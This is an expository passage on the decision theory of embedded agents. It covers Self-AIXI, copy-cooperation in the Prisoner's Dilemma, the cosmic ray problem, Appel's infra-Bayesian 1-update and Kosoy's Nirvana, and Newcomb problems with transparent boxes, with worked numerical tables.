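The agent would do better if it didn't treat the jump as evidence about its own policy. It would then keep the 99%, predict that it would swim under that hypothesis, and jump. Wyeth finds the original Self-AIXI paper inconsistent about whether the agent should update this way, though it seems meant to. Wyeth and colleagues note that one reading of the definition makes Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. But dropping the update doesn't help the agent that starts with s = 0.3, because its doubt doesn't come from conditioning on the jump.

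Exploration does help Self-AIXI. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) have it take a random action with a small fixed probability, and prove that it eventually comes within ε of the best achievable value, where ε depends on the exploration rate. The agent's lists must contain the true environment and its own policy, but the agent need not be sensible off-policy. A swimmer that sometimes jumps at random learns that it nearly always swims after jumping. This result doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem, which is about an agent that doesn't explore.

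Kim and Lee prove a similar result for AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment and instead predicts each action's total future reward directly from its history. This works when the history is its own. If AIQI learned from another policy's history, it could end up valuing actions by what that policy did next. For example, if the other policy always jumped and then sank, AIQI would learn not to jump, even if it could swim well.

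As with Thompson sampling, an agent that has already drowned still meets these guarantees. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI partly because agents that meet some stronger standards are sure to die eventually.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Conditioning on one's own actions can be an advantage when other agents work the same way. Meulemans and colleagues consider agents with third-person hypotheses, each of which describes a whole universe that generates the agent's actions and observations. If these hypotheses are all deterministic, conditioning on an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else. The agent then acts as if it were choosing its universe, taking the action for which the remaining universes have the highest expected reward.

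Their main agent plans all its later actions, as AIXI does, and would jump into the water. Unlike AIXI, it updates its beliefs on its own actions. They work through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player cares only about the current round and gives prior probability α to the hypothesis that its opponent is an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the opponent's policy is an independent draw from the same prior.

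Let b be the player's current probability that its opponent is a copy. A copy will make the same move as the player, but the player's move gives no information about what any other opponent will do. With these payoffs, the expected payoff of cooperating is 2b − 1 higher than that of defecting, so the player cooperates once b is above one half.

Suppose both players have defected in every round so far, and let m be the prior probability that a policy would do this against a defecting opponent. If the players are copies, this history needs one such policy, which has probability m. If they are independent, it needs two, which has probability m². By Bayes' rule,

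b = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Here is how b might grow with α = 0.2 and some illustrative values of m:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The players defect for three rounds, then cooperate from the fourth round on. But if policies that always defect against a defector had a prior probability of 0.3, m could never fall below 0.3 and b could never exceed 0.45, so the players would defect forever.

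The result relies on the players having the same prior and breaking ties in the same way, which makes them copies in fact. It also depends on α, which Meulemans and colleagues argue should be high because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. A prior that favours simple universes therefore favours copies. This supports taking the copy hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that α will be high enough in a particular game.

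For the general case, they define a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be best given its beliefs, which may link its actions to those of the other agents, and those beliefs must correctly predict how play goes. They prove that in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. The theorem requires a grain of truth and also a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability.

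Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium of this kind, if the players think their moves are independent. Mutual cooperation depends on a belief about what would happen after a defection, which neither player ever sees. Two quite different agents could therefore keep cooperating because each wrongly believes that the other would copy its defection. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, which uses the agents' true similarities, but convergence to it requires further conditions.

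Meulemans and colleagues give the agents a grain of truth by using either a reflective oracle or their own construction, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a predictor whose hypotheses are programs that query the predictor's own forecasts instead of an oracle. These hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The definition is circular, so it isn't obvious that any predictor satisfies it, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that one does.

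Wyeth finds that, given a reflective oracle, starting an agent with one list of hypotheses or two makes little difference. Each version gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that its actions are evidence about its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they aren't. But the fraction may be tiny. Neither agent learns much about actions it never takes, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on beliefs about such an action.

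### An agent that reads its own code

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that is certain both players will cooperate can't condition on its own defection, because that would require dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues treat certainty as the limit of less certain beliefs. Suppose both players defect with probability ε and otherwise both cooperate. For any ε above zero, the other player is certain to defect if the agent does. If the agent keeps this conditional probability in the limit as ε goes to zero, defection is worth 1 and cooperation is worth 2, so it cooperates.

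A different series leads to the same certainty but the opposite choice. Suppose each player defects independently with probability ε. As ε approaches zero, so does the other player's chance of defecting, even if the agent defects. Defection is then worth 3 in the limit, so the agent defects. Certainty about what will happen therefore doesn't determine what the agent should expect from the alternative.

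An agent might reach such certainty by reading its own source code. Wyeth points out that self-reflective AIXI would still never divide by zero, because it gives every finite history a positive probability. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues also avoid dividing by zero if the universes they consider include one in which everything happens at random.

But such probabilities can still mislead the agent, as they did the greenhouse controller. Suppose the agent on the island reads its code and becomes almost certain that it will stay. The most probable explanation of a jump might then be that a hardware fault is choosing its actions by coin toss. If the crossing takes two strokes, this gives s = 1/4, although the program would swim if it were working properly. However unlikely the agent thought the fault was, s stays the same as long as no other explanation of a jump is more likely. Wyeth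 leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero.

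## The cosmic ray problem and the step from an outside view to a choice

The agent on the island put an unexpected jump down to a hardware fault, which made jumping look worse than it was. The cosmic ray problem reduces the same mistake to a single choice between two paths. Going left is worth 0.5 and going right is worth 0.8. A cosmic ray may hit the agent's circuits and change its direction. The ray also corrupts whatever the agent decides afterwards, so any act that a ray causes is worth 0. The agent starts with a third-person hypothesis, which has no input for its own choice:

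| What happens | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Left, no ray | 0.980 | 0.5 |
| Right, no ray | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| Right, because of a ray | 0.019 | 0 |

Conditional on going right, the expected utility is

(0.001 × 0.8 + 0.019 × 0) / 0.020 = 0.04.

Going left is worth 0.5, so the agent goes left, as it expected to. If it had gone right by its own decision, it would have got 0.8. As with the greenhouse controller, experience doesn't correct the mistake, because cosmic rays cause nearly all the right turns it observes.

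*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gave an early version of the problem. Its agent almost always takes a worse action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent would pay a large sum to have itself reset, since the rays must have compromised it. Soares and Fallenstein trace the mistake to spurious correlations. The conditional distribution reflects whatever could cause the agent to take the act, which may have nothing to do with what would follow if the agent chose it. Both acts have a positive probability, so the mistake doesn't come from dividing by zero.

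Exploration helps here only if the agent deliberately goes right often enough compared with how often rays send it right. Suppose the agent explores by going right in a fraction ε of cases and rays send it right in 1.9% of cases. The estimated value of going right is then 0.8ε/(ε + 0.019), which exceeds 0.5 only if ε exceeds about 3.2%. An agent that explores 1% of the time estimates the value of going right at 0.28 and keeps going left.

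Intervening on the act gives a better answer. Under causal decision theory, the agent cuts the link from the ray to its act, so the ray has probability 0.019 whichever path it considers. Going right is then worth 0.981 × 0.8 = 0.785, going left is worth 0.981 × 0.5 = 0.49, and the agent goes right. To do this, the agent needs a model that contains the link, but the table only lists what happens and how often. Soares and Fallenstein add that an accurate description of the world would contain transistors rather than "the agent's action" as a basic item. It may be hard to say which transistors make up the action, for example if the agent runs on several machines. Treating the action as a single item can also discard relevant facts. If some actions take more computation than others, choosing a more demanding one might overheat the machine.

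### Beliefs without a single probability

Alexander Appel proposed a different solution in an April 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum. His solution uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and learning that he developed with the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy. In this theory, an agent's beliefs form an infradistribution, which in the simplest case is a set of probability distributions. The agent values each plan by the lowest expected utility it has under any distribution in the set.

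Suppose the agent has Knightian uncertainty about a coin and knows only that its probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3 to the agent, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.4. These values add up to 0.7, although holding both bets pays 1 for certain, so no single probability of heads could produce them. The valuations are pessimistic, but if the true distribution is among those the agent considers possible, a plan's average payoff is at least the value the agent gives it.

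Statisticians and philosophers had long studied sets of distributions under the name "imprecise probability". Infradistributions are more general because each member of the set may also carry a fixed amount of guaranteed utility, and its probabilities may add up to less than 1. Both features are needed to describe what is left of a distribution after an update.

### Updating without rescaling

In an ordinary Bayesian update, the agent discards the outcomes that conflict with what it has learned, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Appel leaves out the rescaling. It doesn't change how the agent ranks plans after an observation, because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same number.

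The same holds when the agent is weighing several hypotheses. Suppose it considers two equally likely ones, which gave the observation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Given the observation, a certain plan is worth 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.4 under the second. By Bayes' rule the weights of the hypotheses become 0.2 and 0.8, so the plan is worth

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Without rescaling, the weights remain at one half and the plan scores

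0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.25.

Every plan's score is half what it was, so the ranking is the same. The agent still accounts for how well each hypothesis predicted the observation, because a hypothesis that predicted it badly has less of its probability left.

Rescaling a set of distributions loses information, because each distribution would need a different factor, and the results would no longer show which of them had given the observation a higher probability. Without rescaling, though, we have to decide how to count the outcomes outside the event. Suppose a set contains two distributions that give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and that a plan is worth 0.5 within the event under both.

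If outcomes outside the event count as 0, the plan is worth 0.1 under one distribution and 0.4 under the other. The worst case is 0.1, from the distribution that gave the event the lower probability. This is backwards, because the distributions that predicted the event worst would have the most influence on what the agent does next. If outcomes outside the event count as 1, the highest possible utility, the values are 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The worst case is now 0.6, from the distribution that gave the event the higher probability.

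Updating in this way, with no rescaling and with 1 for everything outside the event, is the 1-update. Applied to an act *a*, it gives the value

V(a) = the lowest, over all distributions P in the set, of [expected utility under P from outcomes where *a* occurs + P(*a* does not occur)].

The formula doesn't divide by the probability of the act, so it is defined even for an act the agent is certain not to take. It equals 1 if every distribution gives the act probability zero.

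There is also a more abstract reason for choosing 1. An agent that judges by the worst case can only become more optimistic as it rules out possibilities. If it rules out all of them, it has reached a contradiction, and with no bad case left, the value is 1, the highest possible. When the agent evaluates a right turn, it supposes that it goes right. An outcome in which it goes left contradicts this supposition, so that outcome should also be worth 1. Appel proves that the 1-update is the same operation as leaving the compatible outcomes unchanged and replacing every other outcome with a contradiction.

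The modal agent in the five-and-ten problem works similarly, since any action that PA rules out provably leads to the best outcome. Appel considers that agent's decision theory a special case of his framework.

An agent should use the value 1 only when it updates on its own acts and policies, because an agent that settles on one act no longer cares what would have happened if it had settled on another. When it updates on an observation, it may still care about the possibilities that didn't come true. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that has seen heads still prefers to pay if it keeps counting the tails outcome at its actual utility. Appel's general update rule therefore takes the value of outcomes outside the event as an input, which is 1 for acts and the agent's own utility function for observations.

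### Three encodings of the cosmic ray problem

The original table, taken as a set with only one distribution in it, gives these values:

V(right) = 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.019 × 0 + 0.980 = 0.981

V(left) = 0.980 × 0.5 + 0.020 = 0.51

The agent goes right, against its own forecast. Dropping the rescaling makes no difference when an agent compares plans after an observation, but it changes the decision here because conditioning would have divided by 0.98 for left and by 0.02 for right.

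Going right is the better choice, but the agent makes it for a poor reason. Nearly all of the 0.981 comes from the probability that the agent won't go right, and only 0.0008 comes from the reward for going right. The same calculation would make almost any improbable act attractive. Appel points out that it would be bad to launch nuclear weapons just because one had been confident one wouldn't. If an agent assigns a launch a probability of 1% and a utility of 0, the formula gives the launch a value of 0.99.

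This tendency to defy forecasts is also much broader than the chicken rule or exploration, which affect only actions that the agent has ruled out or finds very improbable. To see how far the 1-update goes, keep the probability of a right turn caused by a ray at 0.019, and let q be the forecast probability of a deliberate right turn. Then

V(right) = 0.981 − 0.2q and V(left) = 0.5095 + 0.5q.

The agent goes right as long as q is below about 0.67. If its forecast adjusts to this behaviour and predicts a right turn with near certainty, the agent goes left. As in Death in Damascus, the only forecast it has no reason to contradict is the one at which its options tie. If its behaviour matched that forecast, it would take the worse path almost a third of the time, even though the other path is simply better.

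Appel concludes that one shouldn't force a decision problem into a single probability distribution. An agent can instead use a set of distributions, which lets it avoid assigning a probability to its own act.

One such set contains two distributions. Under the first, the agent is certain to go left and there is no ray, and under the second, it is certain to go right and a ray hits it. For going left, the distributions give 0.5 and 1, so its value is 0.5. For going right, they give 1 and 0, so its value is 0. The agent therefore goes left. This is the correct choice if its beliefs are accurate, because they describe a world in which it can take either path but going right causes a ray to hit it.

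The other set describes an agent that can intend to go either way, with a probability of 0.01 that a ray reverses its direction:

| Distribution | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Intends left: 0.99 left, 0.01 right because of a ray | 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 = 0.99 |
| Intends right: 0.99 right, 0.01 left because of a ray | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.802 |
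| Worst case | 0.505 | 0.802 |

The agent goes right. An agent that intends to go left actually gets 0.495 on average, and one that intends to go right gets 0.792. The 1-update adds 0.01 to both figures, for the occasions when a ray sends the agent the other way, and this doesn't affect the choice.

Appel regards the problem as dissolved, since each set of beliefs leads to a sensible decision. That seems right as far as the update is concerned. But in the same story, one agent now goes left and two go right, and the two sets differ over whether going right brings on a ray. Neither the original table nor the update determines whether it does. Whoever writes down the set has to decide, much as a causal theorist has to decide whether an arrow runs from the ray to the act or from the act to the ray. The set lets them state their answer without also stating how likely the agent is to take each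 path.

### When the pull to defy a forecast appears

Under a distribution P, any act a has a value of at least 1 − P(a), however badly it turns out. If no distribution in the set gives an act a probability above 2%, the act is worth at least 0.98, and the agent is likely to take it. This incentive disappears if even one distribution in the set gives the act probability 1. That distribution adds no value for the act not occurring, so the act can't be worth more than its expected utility under that distribution. In the set with two certainties, one distribution gives probability 1 to a right turn and a ray, which keeps the value of going right at 0 even though the other distribution gives going right probability 0.

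A distribution that gives an act a low probability can still lower the act's value, if the expected utility it gives the act is low enough. In an example of Appel's, one distribution gives a policy a probability of 1 and an expected utility of 0.8. Another gives the policy a probability of only 0.3 and an expected utility of 0.1. The second distribution values the policy at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. The policy's overall value is 0.73, because that is lower than 0.8.

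An agent may also give prior weights to several infradistributions. The value of an act is then the weighted average of the values that the infradistributions give it. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the single distribution from the original table and weight 1 − w to the set with two certainties. Then

V(right) = 0.981w and V(left) = 0.51w + 0.5(1 − w).

With w = 0.1, going right is worth 0.098 and going left 0.501, so the agent goes left. It goes right only if w is more than about 0.52. A hypothesis that predicts the agent's action can therefore lead it to do the opposite only if the hypothesis has a lot of weight or the alternatives are almost as good.

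#### Counting impossibility as infinite

The number 1 comes from limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1. If utilities have no upper limit, a contradiction has infinite value, and the act has infinite value under every distribution that gives it a probability below 1. Only distributions that give the act probability 1 can then affect its value.

This makes no difference in the set with two certainties, where the agent still goes left. But in the original table neither act is certain, so both are worth infinity and the agent can't compare them. The same happens with the two intentions, because a 1% chance of a ray makes both directions uncertain. Prior weights don't help either. If a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion gives an act a probability of 0.99, the act is worth infinity, whatever the other hypotheses predict. Appel calls this update "spectacularly aggressive" and advises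 against it in cases like these.

The two intentions show that it matters which event the agent updates on. Suppose it updates on the command that the program sends and then observes the direction in which it moves. Each distribution then gives one command probability 1 and the other probability 0. Sending "left" is worth 0.495 and sending "right" is worth 0.792. These are the true averages, and the 1-update and the infinite update agree.

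#### Why the agent should be so uncertain about itself

Knightian uncertainty suits things that are hard to predict because they have more computing power than the predictor or because they work against it. Appel argues that both reasons apply when one part of an agent forecasts what the agent will do and the agent defies the forecast. The agent takes the finished forecast, calculates further, and acts to make a confident forecast wrong, as the contrary program in the diagonal argument does to its predictor. So the forecasting part has good reason not to assign a single probability to what the agent will do.

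This also lets the man in Damascus deliberate without assigning a probability to his own act, as Levi and Spohn thought he should. He could have one distribution for each city, each certain that he goes there, and compare the cities by their worst cases. The argument is less convincing once the agent has such a set of distributions. With the two intentions, the agent reliably goes right, and anyone who has worked through the table can predict this. Its uncertainty about itself then serves to give a defined, sensible value to the path it doesn't take, and is no longer a sign that it is unpredictable.

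### Four kinds of hypothesis

In the cosmic ray problem, the agent started from a description of the world that included its own behaviour and ended with a value for each act. Appel treats this as one case of translating between kinds of hypothesis. A hypothesis can be third-person or first-person, and either kind can be static, covering all of time at once, or dynamic, describing how things develop from one step to the next.

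| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | Beliefs about the complete history of the world | Beliefs about the starting state, and a rule that takes each state to the next |
| First-person | For each policy, beliefs about the resulting sequence of actions and observations | Beliefs about the starting state, and a rule that takes a state and an action to the next observation and state |

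The table of probabilities for the two paths is third-person and static. A physicist's simulation of the agent's circuits and the particles flying through them would be third-person and dynamic, because it computes what the circuits do and leaves no choice open. Reinforcement learning mostly uses first-person dynamic hypotheses, in which the agent supplies an action at each step and the environment responds. Updateless decision theory needs first-person static hypotheses, because it compares whole policies by their results.

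Appel asks when one can translate between the four forms of a hypothesis and back without changing anything. He doesn't argue that any one of them is the correct form.

#### From third person to first person

To turn a static third-person hypothesis into a first-person one, the agent performs a 1-update on "this is my policy" for each policy and reads off the actions and observations that follow. At each step of the dynamic version, the agent runs the rule forward once, performs a 1-update on the action in question, and reads off the next observation and state.

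Updating on its own policy is the obvious way for an agent to turn its third-person view into a first-person one, and Appel attributes diagonalization to this step. An agent that does this will be drawn to any policy that is unlikely under its third-person view. The attraction arises without an added rule such as the chicken rule or exploration. It also varies in strength, so the agent can weigh it against the ordinary benefits of other policies.

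The attraction can easily dominate the choice between whole policies, because there are so many of them. Suppose an agent acts three times, choosing between two actions each time, and sees one of two observations after each action. By the third action it may have seen any of four sequences of observations, so a policy specifies 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, and there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. If a single distribution makes all of them equally likely, each has a probability of 1/128 and is worth at least 0.992. The difference between a perfect policy and a disastrous one is then less than 0.008. With a slightly uneven distribution, the agent would choose mostly by how improbable each policy was. A third-person hypothesis that includes the agent's policy therefore needs a set of distributions in which every policy is probable under at least one distribution.

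#### From first person to third person

Translating a first-person hypothesis into a third-person one requires adding something about the agent's policy, which the first-person hypothesis leaves out. Appel adds total uncertainty, the set of all probability distributions over policies. The third-person hypothesis then describes what happens under each policy but doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. Appel describes this as a view on which the agent has free will. In the dynamic version, the total uncertainty is about the agent's next action. If the agent can't observe parts of the world, the translation also keeps every state of those parts that fits the observations.

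The set with two certainties is a small example. It combines two conditional statements, "if left, then no ray" and "if right, then a ray", with total uncertainty about the direction. Strictly, the set should also contain every mixture of the two distributions, but adding them changes no values, because a weighted average of two numbers is never lower than the smaller one.

#### When the round trip loses nothing

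Suppose an agent starts with a first-person hypothesis that gives each policy π a value W(π) between 0 and 1. It adds total uncertainty about its policy to get a third-person hypothesis, then performs a 1-update on a policy π₀. Under every other policy, the outcome contradicts the event and counts as 1. Under π₀, the value is W(π₀), which is the worst case because it is at most 1. The agent therefore gets back the value it started with, whatever the policy or utility function.

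A trip that starts from a third-person hypothesis can change it. The original table for the two paths gives the whole situation an expected utility of

0.980 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.491.

Translating the hypothesis into first-person form gives 0.51 for left and 0.981 for right. Adding total uncertainty about the choice then gives the lower of these, 0.51. This doesn't recover the original hypothesis, because the translation has turned part of the forecast about the agent's behaviour into guaranteed utility.

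With the two certainties, the situation is worth 0 at the start (the lower of 0.5 and 0) and stays at 0 to the end. With the two intentions, it is worth 0.495 at the start. This value rises to 0.505 if the agent updates on the direction it moves, and stays at 0.495 if the agent updates on the command it sends.

These results illustrate Appel's general condition. The round trip leaves a third-person hypothesis unchanged if the hypothesis consists of an account of what follows from each policy and total uncertainty about which policy the agent has. Appel proves that for such hypotheses, when each state records the agent's policy and a history that the policy could produce, all four kinds are interchangeable, and every route for translating between them gives the same result. If the states record the history but not the policy, this holds only for a narrower class of hypotheses, which he calls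 pseudocausal.

An agent can faithfully recover a first-person hypothesis from a third-person one only if the third-person hypothesis already specifies what would happen under each policy. A forecast that mixes the agent's choices, its faults and the weather into one distribution doesn't specify this, and updating can't add it.

If the answers are available, the same form suits both the swimmer on the island and the robot at the disaster site. The policy of jumping and then swimming is worth 1, so the swimmer jumps, without having to predict whether it will keep to the policy. If the robot adopts the policy of entering the room and behaving properly, there is a 70% probability that radiation will make it misbehave. This policy is worth 0.3, so the robot stays out. The interference is treated as a consequence of the policy, unlike in AIXI's plans. The robot still has to learn the 70% figure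 somehow.

#### Between static and dynamic

One can easily turn a dynamic hypothesis into a static one by applying its rule repeatedly and recording what happens. In the first-person version, the agent's policy supplies the actions. For infradistributions, this requires some technical conditions to ensure that the values converge as the number of steps grows.

The opposite direction is harder, because a static hypothesis can contain connections that no step-by-step rule would produce. Suppose the weather each day always matches the weather a year earlier, and nothing in between carries any trace of it. A rule that looks only at the present state can't reproduce this pattern. Appel has no general solution and uses a device he admits is a bit of a cheat. The starting state includes a hidden "destiny", the complete future history, and the rule reveals one more piece of it at each step. All the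 uncertainty is then about which destiny the world started with.

In the first-person version, the destiny includes the agent's own next action, but the rule also has to accept other actions. If the agent takes the destined action, the next observation appears and the destiny advances one step. If it does anything else, the result is a contradiction, which counts as 1. So the agent has an incentive to defy forecasts here too, at the level of single actions.

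#### Finding the agent in the world

In Appel's theorems, the states consist of policies, actions and observations, so it is always clear which part of the world is the agent. A physical description would list particles or transistors, and would need a further rule for reading the agent's policy off them. Soares and Fallenstein raised this difficulty about causal models, and Appel leaves it for later work. His theorems also assume an agent that never dies and never forgets. A cosmic ray could break these assumptions by rewriting the agent's program instead of reversing one turn. The agent would then have one policy before the ray and another after it, and the rule would have to specify which one the agent should update on.

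## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and predictors that can be proved wrong

An agent that judges plans by their worst case can fail at Newcomb's problem. Suppose it has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, the opaque box is worth 0.9 if full and 0 if empty, and the other box adds 0.05. The worst case is then 0 for one-boxing and 0.05 for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes. But a one-boxer can only find the opaque box empty if the predictor was wrong, which never happens in this problem.

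### Nirvana

Kosoy's solution was to give these impossible cases such high utility that a pessimist ignores them. Whenever the agent's choice contradicts the prediction, the agent counts the history as ending in Nirvana, an imaginary outcome with the maximum utility, 1.

| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.9 | 1 (contradiction) | 0.9 |
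| Take both boxes | 1 (contradiction) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The agent now one-boxes. It never expects to reach Nirvana, because it plans for the worst case and Nirvana is never the worst case. Its experience is also consistent with the assumption, because a perfect predictor never makes a prediction the agent could contradict.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy said that Nirvana began as an ad hoc device with infinite utility. Kosoy and Appel then noticed that they could replace it with an empty set of possible outcomes, which is how their theory represents a contradiction. The 1-update already gives contradictions the maximum utility, so nobody has to add Nirvana by hand.

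*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer treatment, does not use Nirvana. It uses losses instead of utilities, and each state of its model records which policy the predictor expects. If the agent departs from that policy, the model ends the history and removes its probability. The remaining probabilities sum to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction has a loss of 0, which corresponds to a utility of 1.

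In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, this gives the same advice as evidential decision theory to an agent that is certain the predictor is right. The two differ when the agent observes something before it acts. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner may send a letter demanding $1,000. The letter says that either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. The blackmailer sends it only if this statement is true.

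An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays after receiving the letter, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But an owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and so loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $10,000 for an owner who would refuse.

The worst-case agent also has to consider mispredictions. If it would pay but the blackmailer expects it to refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites. Paying then contradicts the prediction, so the expected loss is 0. If it would refuse but the blackmailer expects it to pay, refusing contradicts the prediction whenever the letter comes, and the expected loss from termites is still $10,000. The worst-case expected losses are therefore $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so the agent refuses. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*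 analyzes this case and also finds that the agent pays in counterfactual mugging.

### When the agent can see into the box

Now make both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. An agent that sees an empty box takes both, since it has nothing to gain by leaving the other one. This leaves two policies, which differ only in what the agent does if the box is full:

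| | Predicted: one box if full | Predicted: both if full | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both if full | 1 (contradiction) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The agent is indifferent between the two policies, even though the first is much better when the predictor is right. Suppose the agent would take one box if that box were full, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both. The agent then finds the box empty and takes both, as the predictor expected. Because the prediction was about what it would do with a full box, the agent can't refute it, and the history doesn't end in Nirvana.

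The problem is easy if the prediction is about an empty box instead. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take one box if it is empty and both if it is full. A predictor that predicts this policy correctly fills the box, and the agent takes both. A predictor that gets it wrong shows the agent an empty box, and the agent refutes the prediction by taking one. This policy scores 0.95, while always taking both boxes scores 0.05. The agent never sees an empty box, but it benefits from what it would do if it saw one, because a misprediction would show it one.

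#### A box that is sometimes full by mistake

The agent can also do well in the full-box version if the predictor occasionally slips. Suppose that when the predictor means to leave the box empty, it fills it by mistake with probability 0.1. An agent that would take one full box then has some chance of refuting a misprediction. If the predictor expects it to take both, its policy is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145.

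Taking both boxes in either case is worth

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

These are the worst cases for the two policies, so the agent one-boxes if the box is full. But the margin is tiny and exists only because Nirvana is worth slightly more than two full boxes. The agent also badly undervalues its policy, which gets 0.9 when the predictor is right.

Repetition helps, because one contradiction is enough to send the whole history to Nirvana. If the predictor makes the same misprediction in each of n rounds, the agent exposes it at least once with probability

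1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65% for ten rounds. If utility is the average over rounds, the one-boxing policy is then worth about 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.67. A predictor that errs in only eight of the ten rounds would lower this slightly, to 0.66. Over 77 rounds or more, even a single misprediction adds more through the chance of Nirvana than it takes away, so the worst case is an accurate predictor and the policy scores the full 0.9. Taking both boxes still scores 0.14.

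In the interview, Kosoy mentioned two ways to handle the version without mistakes. One is to give impossible situations infinitesimal probabilities, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other is to make the agent occasionally do the opposite of what it intends. The predictor forecasts the agent's intention, a random event determines whether the agent carries it out, and the box is full if the resulting action is to take one box. So the box is sometimes full even when the predictor expects the agent to intend to take both, and an agent with a different intention can prove the predictor wrong. Kosoy called both methods a little hacky, but noted that learning agents often need to explore anyway.

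### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal problems

Appel classifies decision problems by how outcomes can depend on the agent. Each class needs a different kind of state to describe the world:

| Class | What outcomes can depend on | What a state contains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actions the agent takes | An environment: a rule giving the next observation after any sequence of actions and observations |
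| Pseudocausal | Also what the agent would do in other situations, if they have positive probability | A destiny: a complete sequence of actions and observations |
| Acausal | The agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations of probability zero | A destiny and a policy |

Each class includes the ones above it. The ordinary Newcomb's problem counts as causal because the agent sees what is in the opaque box only after choosing. An environment that responds to one-boxing with $1,000,000 and to two-boxing with $1,000 therefore reproduces every observation. Calling the problem causal in this sense doesn't mean that the choice physically causes the money to be there.

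Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal but not causal. It isn't causal because what the agent receives on tails depends on what it would have done on heads. It is pseudocausal because heads comes up half the time, and the agent can then contradict a misprediction. XOR blackmail is pseudocausal for a similar reason. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is acausal if the predictor never errs and predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. An agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one, but it is still penalized for what it would do if it saw one.

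In a pseudocausal model, the world starts with a destiny, and any action that departs from it leads to a contradiction. The agent therefore affects the world only by making some destinies impossible. In an acausal model, the agent first updates the starting state on its own policy. This ensures that the predictor uses the agent's actual policy, even if the agent never gets the chance to refute a wrong one.

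A pseudocausal problem can be translated into a causal one without changing the value of any policy. The translation adds Nirvana as an ordinary state that the agent can never leave, and assigns a value of 1 to any history that reaches it. Translating an acausal problem into a pseudocausal one can change these values, because it removes the policy from the state and so allows the predictor to be wrong. With transparent boxes, this lowers the value of one-boxing from 0.9 to 0.05.

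#### The cost of a misprediction and the chance to expose it

Appel gives an example in which a wrong prediction is especially harmful. An agent has died, and the Egyptian god Anubis decides whether it enters the afterlife or is eaten by a monster. The judgment depends entirely on what the agent would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife. If Anubis predicts this wrongly, the agent probably loses everything and has only a tiny chance of proving the mistake.

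If contradictions are worth 1, strict pseudocausality requires that a misprediction never leaves the agent worse off than an accurate prediction would, whatever its utility function, so the agent's worst case is always an accurate predictor. The problem where the box is sometimes full by mistake fails this requirement, since a misprediction lowers the value of one-boxing from 0.9 to 0.145. It is still pseudocausal under the looser definition, because every situation that affects the outcome has positive probability.

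Appel also defines a weaker condition, which lets a misprediction have a large effect if the agent has a good enough chance of exposing it. Let D be the total variation distance between what happens under the misprediction and what would happen under an accurate one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For some number x between 0 and 1, the condition requires

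probability of exposing the misprediction ≥ x × D.

If an accurate prediction allows several distributions, D is the distance to the nearest of them. When the condition holds and all ordinary utilities are between 0 and x, allowing mispredictions doesn't change the value of any policy.

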